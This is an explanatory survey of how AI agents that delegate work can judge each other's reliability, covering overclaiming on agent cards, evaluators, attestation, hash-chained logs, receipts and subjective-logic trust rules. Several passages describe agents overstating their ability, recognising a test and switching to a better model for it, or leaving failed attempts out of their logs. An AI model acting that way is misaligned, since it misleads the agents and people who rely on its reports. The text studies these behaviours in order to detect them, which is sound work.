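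A test with real models gives weaker support. Prakash used Claude Sonnet, the smaller Claude Haiku, and a version of Haiku that was limited to one- or two-sentence answers but claimed the highest quality. On ten reasoning tasks, Sonnet graded each answer out of ten. Routing by claimed quality scored 8.90, against 9.30 for random choice. Always choosing Sonnet, the best model, also scored 9.30, so the tasks or the grading barely separated good choices from random ones. Sonnet also graded some of its own answers, and with ten tasks, a difference of 0.4 could easily be chance.

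### A market for lemons

A sensible caller would stop believing scores that anybody can inflate. Mittal argues that this distrust is also harmful, because reliable agents then lose their reward. The argument comes from the economist George Akerlof, who described a used-car market in 1970 in which only sellers know which cars have hidden faults (the "lemons"). Buyers won't pay more than an average car is worth, so owners of good cars keep them, the average gets worse, and buyers offer still less.

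Mittal supposes that there are two types of agent, with a high probability r_H or a low probability r_L of giving a correct result. Operators know which type they have, but callers see only the cards. If a share λ of the agents are reliable, a caller who picks one expects a correct result with probability

ρ = λr_H + (1 − λ)r_L.

In Mittal's simulation, r_H is 0.92 and r_L is 0.55. If half the agents are reliable, ρ is 0.735. Suppose C is unreliable, and its operator could make it reliable by paying for a better model and more testing. Callers can't see the improvement, so they would still expect a correct result 73.5 per cent of the time and pay C accordingly. The operator would pay for the improvement and earn nothing extra. Every other operator faces the same calculation, so none invests, and the market ends with agents that are right 55 per cent of the time. Operators whose agents are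 already reliable may also leave if they can earn more elsewhere.

Better wording on the cards can't prevent this. If a phrase persuaded callers that an agent was reliable, operators of unreliable agents would copy it, since copying takes no effort, and callers would learn to ignore it.

The result depends on callers having no information except the cards. In practice, A sees the work it gets back and can sometimes tell that it is bad, and a well-known operator has a reputation to protect. Mittal is most concerned about faults that are hard to see. In his example, a planning agent hires another agent to summarise a contract's indemnification clauses, which specify who compensates whom for losses. The second agent runs on a cheap model that writes fluent legal prose but confuses the parties. It reports no error, and the planner puts the wrong summary into its final document.

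That example doesn't fit the model perfectly, because the model assumes that operators know how reliable their agents are. Mittal says an agent may overstate its ability because it is sincerely wrong about itself. If its operator doesn't know this, incentives to be honest won't help, but a test could still reveal that the agent is unreliable.

### When reliable agents can stand out

Mittal's solution is to make a false claim expensive. Suppose an agent that callers believe to be reliable earns $100 a month, and one they believe to be unreliable earns $60. The gain from a successful overclaim, g, is $40. Suppose also that agents can earn a credential by passing a test. Passing costs the operator of a reliable agent c_H, for example $10. The operator of an unreliable agent can also get the credential, but has to pay an extra cost c, perhaps for many attempts or for people to do the work.

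Callers can tell the two types apart by the credential if two conditions hold:

- c_H ≤ g, so that the credential is worth its cost to a reliable agent. Here, $10 is less than $40.
- c_H + c > g, so that it is not worth its cost to an unreliable one. Here, c must be more than $30.

The second condition means that the cost of sustaining an overclaim must exceed the gain from it. If the test costs reliable agents nothing, the condition becomes c > g, the form Mittal uses most. Investing in reliability can also become worthwhile again. In this example, an operator would earn $40 more a month and pay $10 for the credential, so it would spend up to $30 a month to make its agent reliable.

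The proof assumes that operators care only about expected profit, that callers draw correct conclusions from the credential, and that agents earn more when callers think they are more reliable. The most demanding assumption is that the test costs an unreliable agent more than a reliable one. It requires someone to set tasks and recognise the right answers, which is harder for a negotiation strategy than for arithmetic. Even when these assumptions hold, the model has other equilibria in which callers ignore the credential. Mittal excludes them with a standard refinement from game theory that restricts what callers may believe about an agent that unexpectedly gets the credential.

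Reputation can add to the cost of an overclaim, because an agent that callers catch may lose its future earnings. Mittal estimates the loss at about

δpg / (1 − δ),

where p is the chance that callers detect the overclaim in any one period and δ is the value that the operator places on a dollar in the next period compared with one now. If δ is 0.9 and p is 20 per cent, the expected loss is 1.8g, which is more than the gain. If p is only 5 per cent, the loss is 0.45g, and reputation alone doesn't deter the operator. The estimate also assumes that the operator can't cheaply start again under a new name.

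Mittal reports no measurements of a live system. In his simulation, reliability fell to 0.55 when callers relied on cards alone and stayed near 0.92 when agents lost one and a half times as much by overclaiming as they gained. But he chose both reliability figures and queried no language model. The simulation illustrates the proofs but does not show how large the effect is among real agents or what a sufficient test would cost.

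### Better evidence in the card

Mittal proposes a "Trust Layer" on top of A2A and MCP that would replace the bare claim on a card with something A can check. For example, C's card might list its accuracy at summarising indemnification clauses as about 91 per cent, along with the benchmark used, its size and the test date. The card would also note that accuracy falls on texts longer than about 8,000 tokens (roughly 6,000 English words), and that the figure applies to version 3.2 of the software and expires after thirty days.

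A larger test lets A estimate C's accuracy more precisely. If C got 91 of 100 test contracts right, its true accuracy on such contracts is plausibly between 84 and 95 per cent. With 910 right out of 1,000, the range narrows to between 89 and 93 per cent. The expiry date limits how long A can keep relying on the figure if C's model changes without notice.

A2A lets a card declare extensions that other agents may ignore, so operators could add this information without breaking compatibility. An agent that finds no such information would treat the other agent with caution. Mittal has not yet written a schema for the new fields. Prakash suggests a simpler addition, a label showing whether a score comes from the agent itself, the routing software's observations or an outside evaluator. An agent could put a false label on its own score, though, so outside evaluators would have to sign theirs.

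A can also run its own tests on C. Before it sends the real contract, it sends one that the company's lawyers have already summarised and compares the results. A few such tests don't reliably separate good agents from bad ones. An agent that is right 55 per cent of the time has a 5 per cent chance of passing five independent tests, but one that is right 92 per cent of the time has only a 66 per cent chance. If A insists on five passes, it rejects about a third of the good agents. More tests with a lower pass mark would work better, but A would need more contracts with known answers. C may also recognise a test and use a better model for it.

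Having every client do this separately would be wasteful, so Mittal also wants independent evaluators to test agents and sign the results. An evaluator should publish enough for others to repeat the test, including the benchmark, the random seed and a full transcript. The signed result attests to an agent's ability, unlike a hardware attestation, which concerns the software a machine is running.

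### Who checks the evaluator?

One objection is that A now has to trust the evaluator instead of C. C's operator may be paying for the evaluation, and an evaluator that fails many customers may lose business. Mittal acknowledges the danger, since attackers have compromised certification authorities, and gives three replies.

His first reply is that A doesn't have to trust the evaluator if anybody can repeat the test. Evaluators would record their results in a public log that nobody can alter unnoticed, similar to the logs that browsers use to detect wrongly issued certificates. An evaluator that invented a result would risk being caught. Second, if A trusts no evaluator, it can run its own tests, although this is slower and more expensive. A corrupt evaluator therefore does less harm than a corrupt root authority. Finally, A can compare an evaluator's predictions with the results A itself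 gets, and give less weight to an evaluator that is regularly too generous. An evaluator could also post a bond that it forfeits if repeating the test shows that it inflated a result.

These replies are strongest for work that is easy to check. A can run tests on code and soon learn whether an evaluator's figures are right. With contract summaries, A may not discover a missing clause until a dispute two years later, if ever, so it has little to compare the evaluator's predictions with. Mittal concedes that an evaluator and an operator can profit from collusion until callers notice, and that callers can use a public log to detect invented results but not a biased choice of tests.

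It is also hard to make a test both repeatable and fair. Anybody can repeat a test that uses a public benchmark, but C's operator can train C on the answers. Keeping the benchmark secret prevents this, but then A has to trust the evaluator again. An evaluator could publish each set of questions after using it, but would then have to write new ones. So the objection is partly right, because evaluators reduce the amount of trust that A needs, but A still has to place some trust in them for work it can't check.

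Mittal's remaining remedy is a shared reputation that spreads through the network, as in EigenTrust, an algorithm that computes scores from everyone's ratings.

### Errors along a chain of delegation

A good figure for C is still not a figure for the whole job, because C may be one of several agents that work on it. Mittal imagines a chain of three. The first extracts the obligations from a contract and delegates the clause summaries to the second, which asks the third to resolve cross-references. If each is right 85 per cent of the time, their errors are independent and one error spoils the final answer, the answer is correct with probability

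0.85 × 0.85 × 0.85 ≈ 0.61.

With ten such agents, the probability falls to 20 per cent. This can happen even if no agent in the chain has exaggerated its abilities, and A may see only a confident final answer.

Real errors are unlikely to be independent. Many agents run on the same few models, or on models with similar training data, so a contract that confuses one agent may confuse the others. Mittal gives a lower limit that holds however the errors are related. Each of the three agents is wrong on 15 per cent of contracts, so together they make errors on at most 45 per cent, and the chain is right on at least 55 per cent. The chain does best if all three agents fail on the same contracts, since it then fails only on those.

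A second opinion works the other way. Suppose A gives the same question to three agents and takes the majority answer. Simple arithmetic gives the following chances of a correct result:

| How the errors are related | Chain of three | Majority of three |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 61% | 94% |
| Always on the same inputs | 85% | 85% |
| Never on the same inputs | 55% | 100% |

So shared weaknesses make a chain more reliable than the usual multiplication suggests, but remove the benefit of a vote. Three agents with the same weakness can agree on a wrong answer, and A may trust that answer more than if only one agent had given it.

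The same problem affects checks between steps. If a checker catches a fraction v of an agent's errors, the agent's effective reliability rises from r to

1 − (1 − r)(1 − v).

A checker that catches half the errors raises each agent from 85 to 92.5 per cent, and the chain of three from 61 to 79 per cent if errors are independent. But a checker that runs on the same model as C may miss the same clauses as C, and v could then be close to zero for the errors that matter most. Before A relies on a checker, it should measure what share of C's actual mistakes the checker catches, because a general benchmark score doesn't show this.

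## Attestation and execution records: proving what ran and what it did

An evaluator's score of 91 per cent for C applies to the version the evaluator tested. C's operator might have later switched to a cheaper model, and A would still see the same name, card and signing key. Before A relies on the test, it needs evidence of which software will handle its contract, which remote attestation provides. To rely on C's past work, A also needs a tamper-evident log of that work, so that C's operator can't rewrite it without detection.

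### Checking which software is running

In remote attestation, one computer gives another evidence of the software it has loaded. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) has a standard architecture for this, RATS (Remote ATtestation procedureS), with three main roles. The attester produces signed evidence about itself, the verifier appraises the evidence and issues a result, and the relying party acts on that result. Here C's machine is the attester and A is the relying party. The verifier could be a service run by a chip maker or cloud company, or A could appraise the evidence itself.

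C's machine needs suitable hardware. Some processors have a trusted execution environment, a protected area whose contents even the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read. The processor also has a signing key that it keeps from ordinary software. An exchange could go like this:

1. When C's program loads, the processor measures it by calculating a hash. This is a short code that will almost certainly be different if anybody changes the program.
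2. A sends C a random number that it has never used before, called a nonce.
3. C's program creates a new pair of keys for this conversation. The processor signs the measurement, the nonce and the new public key together. This is the evidence.
4. A passes the evidence to the verifier, which uses the hardware maker's certificates to check that the signature comes from a genuine processor.
5. The verifier compares the measurement with its reference values, which are the hashes of software that somebody has approved. It then sends A a signed result, such as "genuine processor, Clause Reader 2.3.0".
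6. A checks that the evidence contains its own nonce. It then encrypts the contract so that only the program with the new private key can read it.

Without the nonce, C's operator could collect evidence while running the approved software, then replace the software and send the old evidence. If there were no new key, the operator could answer challenges on a machine running the approved software while processing contracts on another.

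C can also get a result from the verifier in advance and show it to all its clients, like a passport. This is faster, but the evidence doesn't contain A's nonce, so A has to rely on the date of the result.

### Whom A still has to trust

Attestation lets A check C's software without taking the operator's word for it, but A now depends on other parties.

| Party | What A relies on it for | What can go wrong |
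|---|---|---|
| Hardware maker | Certifying only genuine processors, and building them to keep their keys secret | An attacker extracts a key and signs false evidence |
| Verifier | Appraising the evidence competently and honestly | It accepts a processor with a known flaw, or invents a result |
| Whoever set the reference values | Approving only software that deserves it | The approved software has a fault |

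Researchers have extracted such keys. In 2018, the Foreshadow attack obtained one from a processor with Intel's SGX, a widely used trusted execution environment.

Reference values connect a measurement, which is only a number, to a particular program. If C's operator publishes its source code, and compiling it always gives exactly the same program, A can calculate the hash itself. A then knows which code C runs, but this isn't very informative for a language model, because nobody can tell how well it summarises contracts by reading the billions of numbers it consists of. Approval therefore has to rest on tests. If the evaluator publishes the hash of the version it tested, A can use attestation to check that C is running that version.

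This works only if the measurement covers the model. Many agents are small programs that send text to a language model on another company's servers. The processor in C's machine would measure only the small program, so the measurement would stay the same if the other company replaced the model.

### Mutual attestation in InterSAGE

C may also want evidence about A, for example that it really acts for the company whose contract it is sending. Zou, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *InterSAGE*, propose a set of protocols for mutual attestation and several related tasks, to work alongside A2A and MCP. Each agent has an Agent Identity Card. An operator writes its own A2A agent card, but a central Global Agent Registry (GAR) signs this one:

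AIC = Sign_GAR(DID ‖ K_pub ‖ S_max).

Here DID is the agent's identifier, K_pub is its public key, and S_max is the largest set of permissions it may ever use. The symbol ‖ means the registry joins the items and then signs them together. Before signing, the registry checks the developer's enrolment, the hash of the code package and the login of the person who operates the agent. It also records where the agent will run.

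When A and C meet, they exchange cards and challenges. As with certificates, each checks that the registry signed the other's card and hasn't revoked it, and that the other agent can sign a fresh challenge with the matching private key. The session then gets only the permissions that both cards allow, and each side's access policy can narrow these further.

This exchange shows that C has the private key for a card that the registry signed. It is weaker evidence about C's software than the hardware exchange above, because the registry checks the code hash only when it issues the card. If the operator later replaced the code and kept the key, C could still answer the challenge, but a fresh measurement would reveal the change.

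The value of C's answer also depends on where C keeps its key. Zou and colleagues define three levels of protection: a file with restricted access for testing, the operating system's keychain for ordinary use, and a trusted execution environment for high-risk work. They require the key to stay within its local trust boundary at every level. But an administrator of C's machine could copy a key kept in a restricted file.

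Zou and colleagues argue that an attacker who takes over an operator's systems still can't pose as another developer or substitute other code, because separate parties control the developer's key, the code and the operator's login. But A relies on the registry to have checked all three. Anyone who stole the registry's signing key could issue a card with any developer and any code hash, just as a corrupt root authority can certify any name.

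InterSAGE also lets an agent advertise a skill with a signed manifest from the skill's author. The manifest includes a hash of the skill's code and names the agent that holds the skill, so another agent can't present the manifest as its own. A would learn that C has a particular contract-summary module and who wrote it, but not how often the module is right or whether it is safe. A valid hash shows only that C's copy matches the code the author published, and that code may itself be vulnerable. Zou and colleagues cite a finding by Cisco that 26 per cent of the agent skills it analysed had security vulnerabilities.

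InterSAGE is so far a design. Zou and colleagues leave the cryptographic proofs and performance measurements to later papers.

### Making a log tamper-evident

Suppose C keeps a log of the contract job. C's software calculates a hash for each entry from that entry and the previous entry's hash, which makes later changes detectable. In the table, e₁ to e₄ are the entries and H is the hash function.

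| Entry | Event | Hash |
|---|---|---|
| e₁ | 14:02, C receives clauses 1 to 20 of contract 114 | h₁ = H(e₁) |
| e₂ | 14:03, C looks up "consequential loss" in a legal database | h₂ = H(h₁ ‖ e₂) |
| e₃ | 14:04, C drafts the summary with its cheaper model | h₃ = H(h₂ ‖ e₃) |
| e₄ | 14:05, C sends the summary to B | h₄ = H(h₃ ‖ e₄) |

C signs each hash and sends B the last one, h₄, with the summary. In a later dispute, C's operator wants to hide its use of the cheaper model. If it changes e₃, then h₃ and h₄ also change. B recalculates the chain from the altered log, gets a different final hash and so detects the change. B can also prove the change to others, since C signed the original h₄.

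If nobody outside C's company had kept h₄, the operator could have changed e₃, recalculated the last two hashes and signed them again, and the new chain would show no sign of the change. This is why *EP Architecture* (2026), a draft submitted to the IETF, does not count a log controlled by a dishonest operator as portable evidence against that operator. The draft addresses disputes that arise months later and involve several organisations. It considers ordinary logs sufficient within one trusted organisation.

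InterSAGE uses a hash chain of this kind, and a protected component called the kernel signs the entries with the agent's key. An earlier system by the same group, BlockA2A, stored its records on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers keep jointly. Zou and colleagues dropped the blockchain because it added delays and fees and every participant needed access to it. But a public ledger provides an independent copy of the records. Without that copy, A has to rely on the kernel not to sign two versions of the same history, or on former clients to have kept the hashes they received.

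A hash chain is inconvenient when a log is long. To check e₃ against the final hash, B needs every later entry, and some may concern other clients. A Merkle tree avoids this by combining hashes in pairs. For the same four entries, C's software calculates

L₁ = H(e₁), L₂ = H(e₂), L₃ = H(e₃), L₄ = H(e₄),

N₁₂ = H(L₁ ‖ L₂), N₃₄ = H(L₃ ‖ L₄),

R = H(N₁₂ ‖ N₃₄).

C signs and publishes only R, the root. To prove that e₃ is in the log, C sends e₃, L₄ and N₁₂ to B. B calculates L₃ from e₃, then N₃₄ from L₃ and L₄, then the root from N₁₂ and N₃₄. If the result equals R, the log contained e₃ when C signed R. B has not seen the other three entries. In a log of about a million entries, the proof needs only 20 hashes.

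The tree can also show that a log has only grown. Suppose B saved the root N₁₂ when the log had two entries. C now sends N₃₄, and B checks that H(N₁₂ ‖ N₃₄) equals the new root. If it does, the first two entries are unchanged.

C could still keep two logs and show B the root of one and A the root of the other. To catch this, clients have to compare the roots they receive, or C has to publish its roots where everyone sees the same ones.

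### Receipts signed by both sides

C could also fill its log with jobs that never happened. A receipt with the client's signature makes this harder:

1. B signs a request that includes a job number and a hash of the clauses, and sends it to C with the clauses.
2. C does the work, then signs a reply that includes a hash of B's request and a hash of the summary.
3. B checks that the summary matches its hash and signs the reply too.

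Both parties keep the receipt. C can't later deny producing this summary, and B can't deny requesting or receiving it. The receipt contains hashes instead of text, so B can show it to A without revealing the contract.

The last step is weak because B already has the summary and may not sign. C then has B's signed request but no proof of delivery. If C withholds the summary until B signs, B has to sign for work it hasn't seen. A third party could hold the summary and the signatures until it has everything, but B and C would both have to trust it.

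The TrustChain protocol, included in the Internet-draft listing *ids by month 202606* (2026), records each interaction in a block to which each party contributes half. A related draft adds a signed, hash-chained log for actions that involve only one party. No other agent signs that log, so an agent assessing it has reason to give it less weight.

Requiring two signatures on a receipt doesn't prevent a Sybil attack, because C's operator could create a hundred clients and have them sign receipts for jobs that never happened. TrustChain's drafts therefore check how the signing agents are connected to the rest of the network, without changing the receipts.

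### A check that anybody can repeat

If receipts are public, A can check somebody else's summary of them by applying a published formula to the same records and comparing the results. *Trust Without Trusting* (Kroehl, 2026) describes a system built on this idea by MolTrust, a company in Zurich. Both parties to an interaction sign a record of it. The system combines the records in a Merkle tree and puts the root on Base, a blockchain that runs on top of Ethereum.

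Each agent also carries a signed file that lists what it may do. In Kroehl's example, a shopping agent may place orders but may not open the shop's administration pages. It may act only between 8 a.m. and 8 p.m. in Zurich, at most 20 times an hour, and only with partners whose trust score is at least 60. If the agent tries to place an order at 9 p.m., the system issues a signed verdict of "deny". Anyone with the file and the request details can apply the same rules and should get the same verdict. The shop decides whether to act on the verdict.

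The trust score in that file is harder to check than the verdict. Kroehl describes it as "registry-computed", and one organisation runs the registry. To recompute a score, A would need the exact formula, all the records that went into it and the rule for which records count. Suppose the score were the share of jobs that clients accepted, and the registry gave C 97 per cent. If A has all 200 records and 188 show an accepted job, the correct figure is 94 per cent, and A can show anyone that the registry is wrong. If the registry leaves out six of the failures and gives A only 194 records, A also gets 97 per cent and does not notice the error. Recomputing a score is therefore useful only if A can also tell that the records are complete.

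Kroehl applies the idea more fully to a different problem. A marketplace or group of companies may publish rules about which agents it admits, and others may want to check that it follows them. Somebody could measure how widely the participants have adopted the rules, but everyone would then have to trust whoever did the measuring. Kroehl's Combined Evidence Protocol replaces this person with a calculation that anyone can repeat. It gives a positive result only if five conditions all hold:

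- A minimum time has passed since the thresholds were fixed and published, so that participants could object.
- At least N organisations rely on the rules, after a filter for false identities.
- These organisations belong to at least K independent clusters.
- No single actor has more than a share X of the votes.
- No single cluster has more than a share Y of the total.

Suppose the thresholds are N = 50, K = 5, X = 10 per cent and Y = 30 per cent, all invented for this example. Sixty organisations in six clusters rely on the rules, the waiting period is over and the largest actor has 8 per cent of the votes. If one cluster has 35 per cent of the total, the result is negative because that share exceeds Y. Somebody could easily exceed N by creating 40 more identities, but if these mostly endorsed each other, they would probably form a single cluster and exceed Y. The protocol finds clusters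 from who endorses whom, not from what organisations declare about themselves.

Everyone who uses the same data gets the same result, so a false announcement is easy to expose. But the conditions describe the organisations that rely on the rules, not C. A would learn from a positive result that adoption is broad and that no one party dominates it, but not whether C writes good summaries.

Permanent public records also conflict with people's right to have their data erased. Kroehl publishes keyed commitments, which are codes that can be matched to a record only with a secret key. Deleting the key leaves the code in place but makes it meaningless, so A can no longer use that record to check a calculation.

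MolTrust has been running since March 2026 in eight areas of business. Kroehl's paper opens with figures from another marketplace, where 69,000 bots with no shared trust system made 165 million transactions. These figures show that agents already trade in large numbers, but they don't measure MolTrust's use.

### Towards a common audit format

The contract job involves three organisations: the company, B's operator and C's operator. Even if each keeps a good log, they may be unable to match their entries because they use different job numbers and formats. Kühlewind (2026), in *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*, asked the IETF in May to take up this problem. The request lists questions that existing logs and authorisation systems can't answer together, such as who started an action, under what authority, and how permissions changed along the way.

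Kühlewind wanted to reuse existing standards where possible, including RATS for attestation, OAuth for delegation and SCITT, a framework for public logs of signed statements. The main addition would be a common data model for audit records. Requests would also carry shared context, perhaps in a web header, so that an auditor could match B's entry for the job with C's. *Agent Auditing Architecture* (2026), a draft from the same month, describes how attestation results and receipts from public logs would fit into an audit trail of this kind. Sweeney (2026), an engineer who replied to the proposal, asked for guidance on chains in which some agents log in with cookies or API keys instead of OAuth. Such chains will probably be common because many services still use those login methods.

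The request was for a session that could lead to a working group, the type of IETF group that writes standards. The IETF's record lists it as declined on 6 July 2026. AUDIT did get a "birds of a feather" session, where people discuss whether a problem is suitable for the IETF, at IETF 127 in San Francisco in November. The agenda allowed 90 minutes and ruled out presentations of specific solutions. Speakers covered three uses: agents that act for individuals, agents that set up cloud services for companies, and the auditing of audio and text. A third of the time was for open discussion of the scope and draft charter, followed by questions to the room.

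AUDIT therefore ended 2026 with a problem statement and a draft charter, but no agreed format for A and C to use. Flanagan's 1 December article mentions it as a birds-of-a-feather session alongside the established OAuth and workload-identity working groups.

Flanagan's concern about privacy also applies to audit records. A user might ask an agent to book a flight that suits a medical condition and gets them to a job interview they are keeping from their employer. The airline needs only the booking details, but an audit trail from the user's request to the purchase could also include the medical condition and the interview.

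### What a genuine record can miss

A log that nobody has altered can still be incomplete. C might write a poor first summary, discard it without an entry, and log only the second attempt. It could also do some of its work on a machine that keeps no log. MolTrust partly addresses this by monitoring the agent from within the operating system, where the agent can't suppress the entries. Such a monitor can detect that C opened a file or contacted a server, but not that its language model misread clause 12. Clients' receipts can also expose gaps, such as a job for which B has a receipt but C's log has no entry.

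A record can also be accurate about a bad input. Suppose B sent C an old draft of the contract. The log correctly gives the hash of the file C received, and the summary may be faithful to that file, but the company signed a different text. If the legal database returned an outdated definition, the log preserves that too. Signatures and hashes protect data only once it has been recorded, so they can't correct earlier errors.

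The quality of the work is harder to establish. Software can check that a summary mentions all twenty clauses and stays under two pages, and outside validators can publish the results of their checks through ERC-8004, a standard for agent registries on Ethereum. But no simple program can decide whether the summary explains an indemnity correctly or leaves out the most important exception. Attestation can show that an approved program wrote the summary, but not that the summary is good.

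Past records may also describe software that C no longer uses. InterSAGE is designed to keep an agent's identity when its keys change, so that its history continues. That history is useful to A only if the agent still behaves the same way. Suppose C has 200 receipts and clients accepted 188 of the jobs, or 94 per cent. C's true acceptance rate is then plausibly between 90 and 97 per cent. But if C replaced its model after the first 160 jobs, only the last 40 are direct evidence about the current model. If clients accepted 36 of those, the rate is 90 per cent and the plausible range widens to 77–96 per cent.

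A can make this correction if each receipt includes a measurement of the software that did the job. A compares those measurements with the one that C's processor signs today and counts only the receipts that match. This is a good reason to combine attestation with execution records, although the comparison again fails if C uses a model on another company's servers. Even when the software matches, C may do worse on A's contract if it is harder than the earlier ones.

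### Records that anybody can forward

When B tells A that C summarises contracts well, A has to trust B to judge C and to report honestly. If B forwards C's attestation result instead, A can check the verifier's signature and its own nonce, so it needs no referral trust in B. The result is equally reliable whether it comes from B, C or a stranger with a poor reputation. It is also just as reliable after passing through ten agents, whereas a recommendation relayed that many times would be close to worthless.

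B can still choose which receipts to forward. Suppose C has done 100 jobs and clients accepted 70 of them. B earns a fee for referrals, so it sends A 50 receipts, all for accepted jobs. Every receipt is genuine, but A might conclude that C almost never fails. The log should therefore sign its number of entries along with the root. A then knows it has seen 50 of 100 receipts, and that C's acceptance rate could be anywhere from 50 to 100 per cent. A can ask C for the others and, if C refuses, count them as failures.

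A must also distinguish the agent that forwards a record from the agents that signed it. Anyone can deliver B's receipt for a contract summary, and A can verify that B marked the work as accepted. But "accepted" is only B's opinion, and B may have skimmed the summary, so A still has to decide how much weight to give that opinion.

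## Subjective logic: weighing a recommendation by trust in its source

Subjective logic is a way of calculating with opinions that may be uncertain. Jøsang, who distinguished functional from referral trust, developed it starting in the late 1990s. One of its rules derives A's trust in C from A's trust in B as an adviser and B's trust in C. The calculation is simple, but it makes sense only if the two kinds of trust are compatible.

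### When trust links form a chain

Jøsang and Pope (2005), in *Semantic Constraints for Trust Transitivity*, define requirements for a valid chain of trust, which Jøsang's tutorial restates:

- The last link is functional trust. B trusts C to summarise contracts.
- Every earlier link is referral trust. A trusts B to recommend agents that summarise contracts.
- All the links concern the same purpose, or the last link concerns a part of it.
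- B actually makes the recommendation. If B trusts C but tells nobody, A can't infer anything.

A also has to know that the recommendation came from B. *Trust Transfer in Distributed Systems* (Dong, Russello and Dulay, 2007) requires that nobody can forge or alter a message, and that an agent receiving a forwarded message can identify the original sender. Digital signatures meet both requirements.

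In Jøsang's example of a longer chain, Bob knows no car mechanics but trusts Claire to know one, and Claire recommends Eric. Alice now has to trust Bob to recommend somebody who can recommend a good mechanic, and this description gets longer with each person added. Jøsang avoids this by using a single purpose, being a good car mechanic, with a functional version (trust in someone as a mechanic) and a referral version (trust in someone's recommendations). The chain ends at the first functional link, which here is Claire's trust in Eric. If Eric recommends another mechanic, Alice can't extend the chain to that person unless Claire also trusts Eric's recommendations.

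### Belief, disbelief and uncertainty

If A has never heard of C, it might put the chance that C does a job well at 50 per cent. It might say the same of an agent that has succeeded in exactly half of 1,000 jobs. A single probability hides the difference between these cases, so subjective logic uses an opinion, which consists of four numbers:

- belief, b, the weight of evidence that the statement is true;
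- disbelief, d, the weight of evidence that it is false;
- uncertainty, u, the weight that the evidence leaves open;
- the base rate, a, which is the probability that A would give the statement without any evidence.

The first three numbers add up to 1. To get a single probability from an opinion, A divides the uncertainty according to the base rate:

E = b + au.

Jøsang, Marsh and Pope (2006), in *Exploring Different Types of Trust Propagation*, show how to get an opinion from a record. Suppose an agent has r successes and s failures, and let n be the total number of results plus 2. Then

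b = r/n, d = s/n, u = 2/n.

Seven successes and one failure give (0.7, 0.1, 0.2). No record gives (0, 0, 1), and E then equals the base rate. Each opinion corresponds to a beta distribution, a curve that shows how plausible each possible success rate is. The curve is flat if there is no evidence and the base rate is one half, and it narrows to a peak as evidence accumulates.

### The discounting rule

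Discounting means giving a recommendation less weight the less A trusts its source. The standard rule multiplies B's belief and disbelief by A's belief in B, and turns the rest into uncertainty:

b_AC = b_AB × b_BC

d_AC = b_AB × d_BC

u_AC = d_AB + u_AB + b_AB × u_BC

Suppose A's opinion of B as an adviser is (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) and B's opinion of C is (0.9, 0.05, 0.05). A's belief in C is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, its disbelief is 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.04, and its uncertainty is 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.24. The last column shows the record that would produce each opinion directly.

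| Opinion | Belief | Disbelief | Uncertainty | Equivalent record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's of B as an adviser | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 16 good recommendations, 2 bad |
| B's of C | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 36 good jobs, 2 bad |
| A's of C | 0.72 | 0.04 | 0.24 | 6 good jobs, a third of a bad one |

With a base rate of one half, B gives C a 92.5 per cent chance of doing the next job well, and A gives it 84 per cent. The amount of evidence changes more. B's 38 jobs with C count for A as much as six to seven jobs of its own, so a few direct jobs with C would outweigh the recommendation.

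A can apply the rule repeatedly along a chain. Suppose another adviser stands between A and B, and A's opinion of that adviser and the adviser's opinion of B are both (0.8, 0.1, 0.1). A's belief in C then falls to 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.58, and its uncertainty rises to 0.39.

### Why distrust of B doesn't become distrust of C

A's disbelief in B adds to A's uncertainty about C, not to its disbelief in C. Jøsang and colleagues interpret disbelief in an adviser as the view that the adviser doesn't know the truth. If B knows nothing about C, its praise gives A no reason to change its opinion of C. In their example, A's opinion of the adviser is (0.1, 0.8, 0.1) and the adviser's opinion is (0.8, 0.1, 0.1). A's resulting opinion is (0.08, 0.01, 0.91), which is almost entirely uncertainty.

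If distrust did carry over, anybody could damage C by getting a disreputable agent to praise it. But A might have reason to think that B lies systematically, recommending bad agents and running down good ones. For this case Jøsang and colleagues offer another rule, on the principle that your enemy's enemy is your friend:

b_AC = b_AB × b_BC + d_AB × d_BC

d_AC = b_AB × d_BC + d_AB × b_BC

With the same two opinions, A now gets (0.16, 0.65, 0.19), so B's praise makes A distrust C. The researchers would use this rule only where the situation makes it plausible, and they doubt it makes sense for chains longer than two links.

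Lin and Dong (2017), in *Clarifying Trust in Social Internet of Things*, use a similar formula for connected devices that ask each other for services. If x is A's trust in B's recommendations and y is B's trust in C, A's trust in C is

xy + (1 − x)(1 − y).

For x = 0.8 and y = 0.9 this gives 0.74, slightly more than multiplying x by y would give. The formula also gives 0.74 for x = 0.2 and y = 0.1, when an untrusted adviser distrusts C. Lin and Dong therefore apply it only if x and y both reach a fairly high threshold.

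Jøsang and colleagues suggest a third rule for advice from strangers, which multiplies the advice by the adviser's expected reliability, E, which includes the base rate. Suppose a traveller comes to a town known for its honest citizens and asks the first person they meet for a good mechanic. The standard rule gives the answer no weight because the traveller has no evidence about this person. The third rule does give it weight. However, if the base rate for honesty is 0.99 and the citizen is completely sure that a mechanic is good, the traveller ends up with a belief of 0.99 based on a stranger's word. The researchers suggest restricting this rule to the last link of a chain.

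### What an endorsement proves

The three rules disagree because each makes a different assumption about what B reports when A can't rely on it. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, makes that assumption explicit. Let g be the share of agents that are good, p the share of good agents that B endorses, and q the share of bad agents that B endorses. If B endorses C, the probability that C is good is

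gp / (gp + (1 − g)q).

Suppose 30 per cent of agents are good, and B endorses 90 per cent of the good ones and 20 per cent of the bad ones. Out of 1,000 agents, B endorses 270 good ones and 140 bad ones, so an endorsed agent is good with probability 270/410, or about 0.66. If B has assessed C and declined to endorse it, the probability that C is good is 30/590, or about 0.05.

Now suppose that B endorses 90 per cent of good agents and 90 per cent of bad ones. It endorses 270 good agents and 630 bad ones, so an endorsed agent is good with probability 0.3, the same as before the endorsement. The quality of B's own contract summaries doesn't appear in the formula, so B's skill matters only if it helps B tell good agents from bad ones.

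If B endorses 20 per cent of good agents and 90 per cent of bad ones, an endorsement lowers the probability that an agent is good from 0.3 to about 0.09. The enemy's-enemy rule suits this case, whereas the standard rule suits an adviser whose bad advice is unrelated to the truth.

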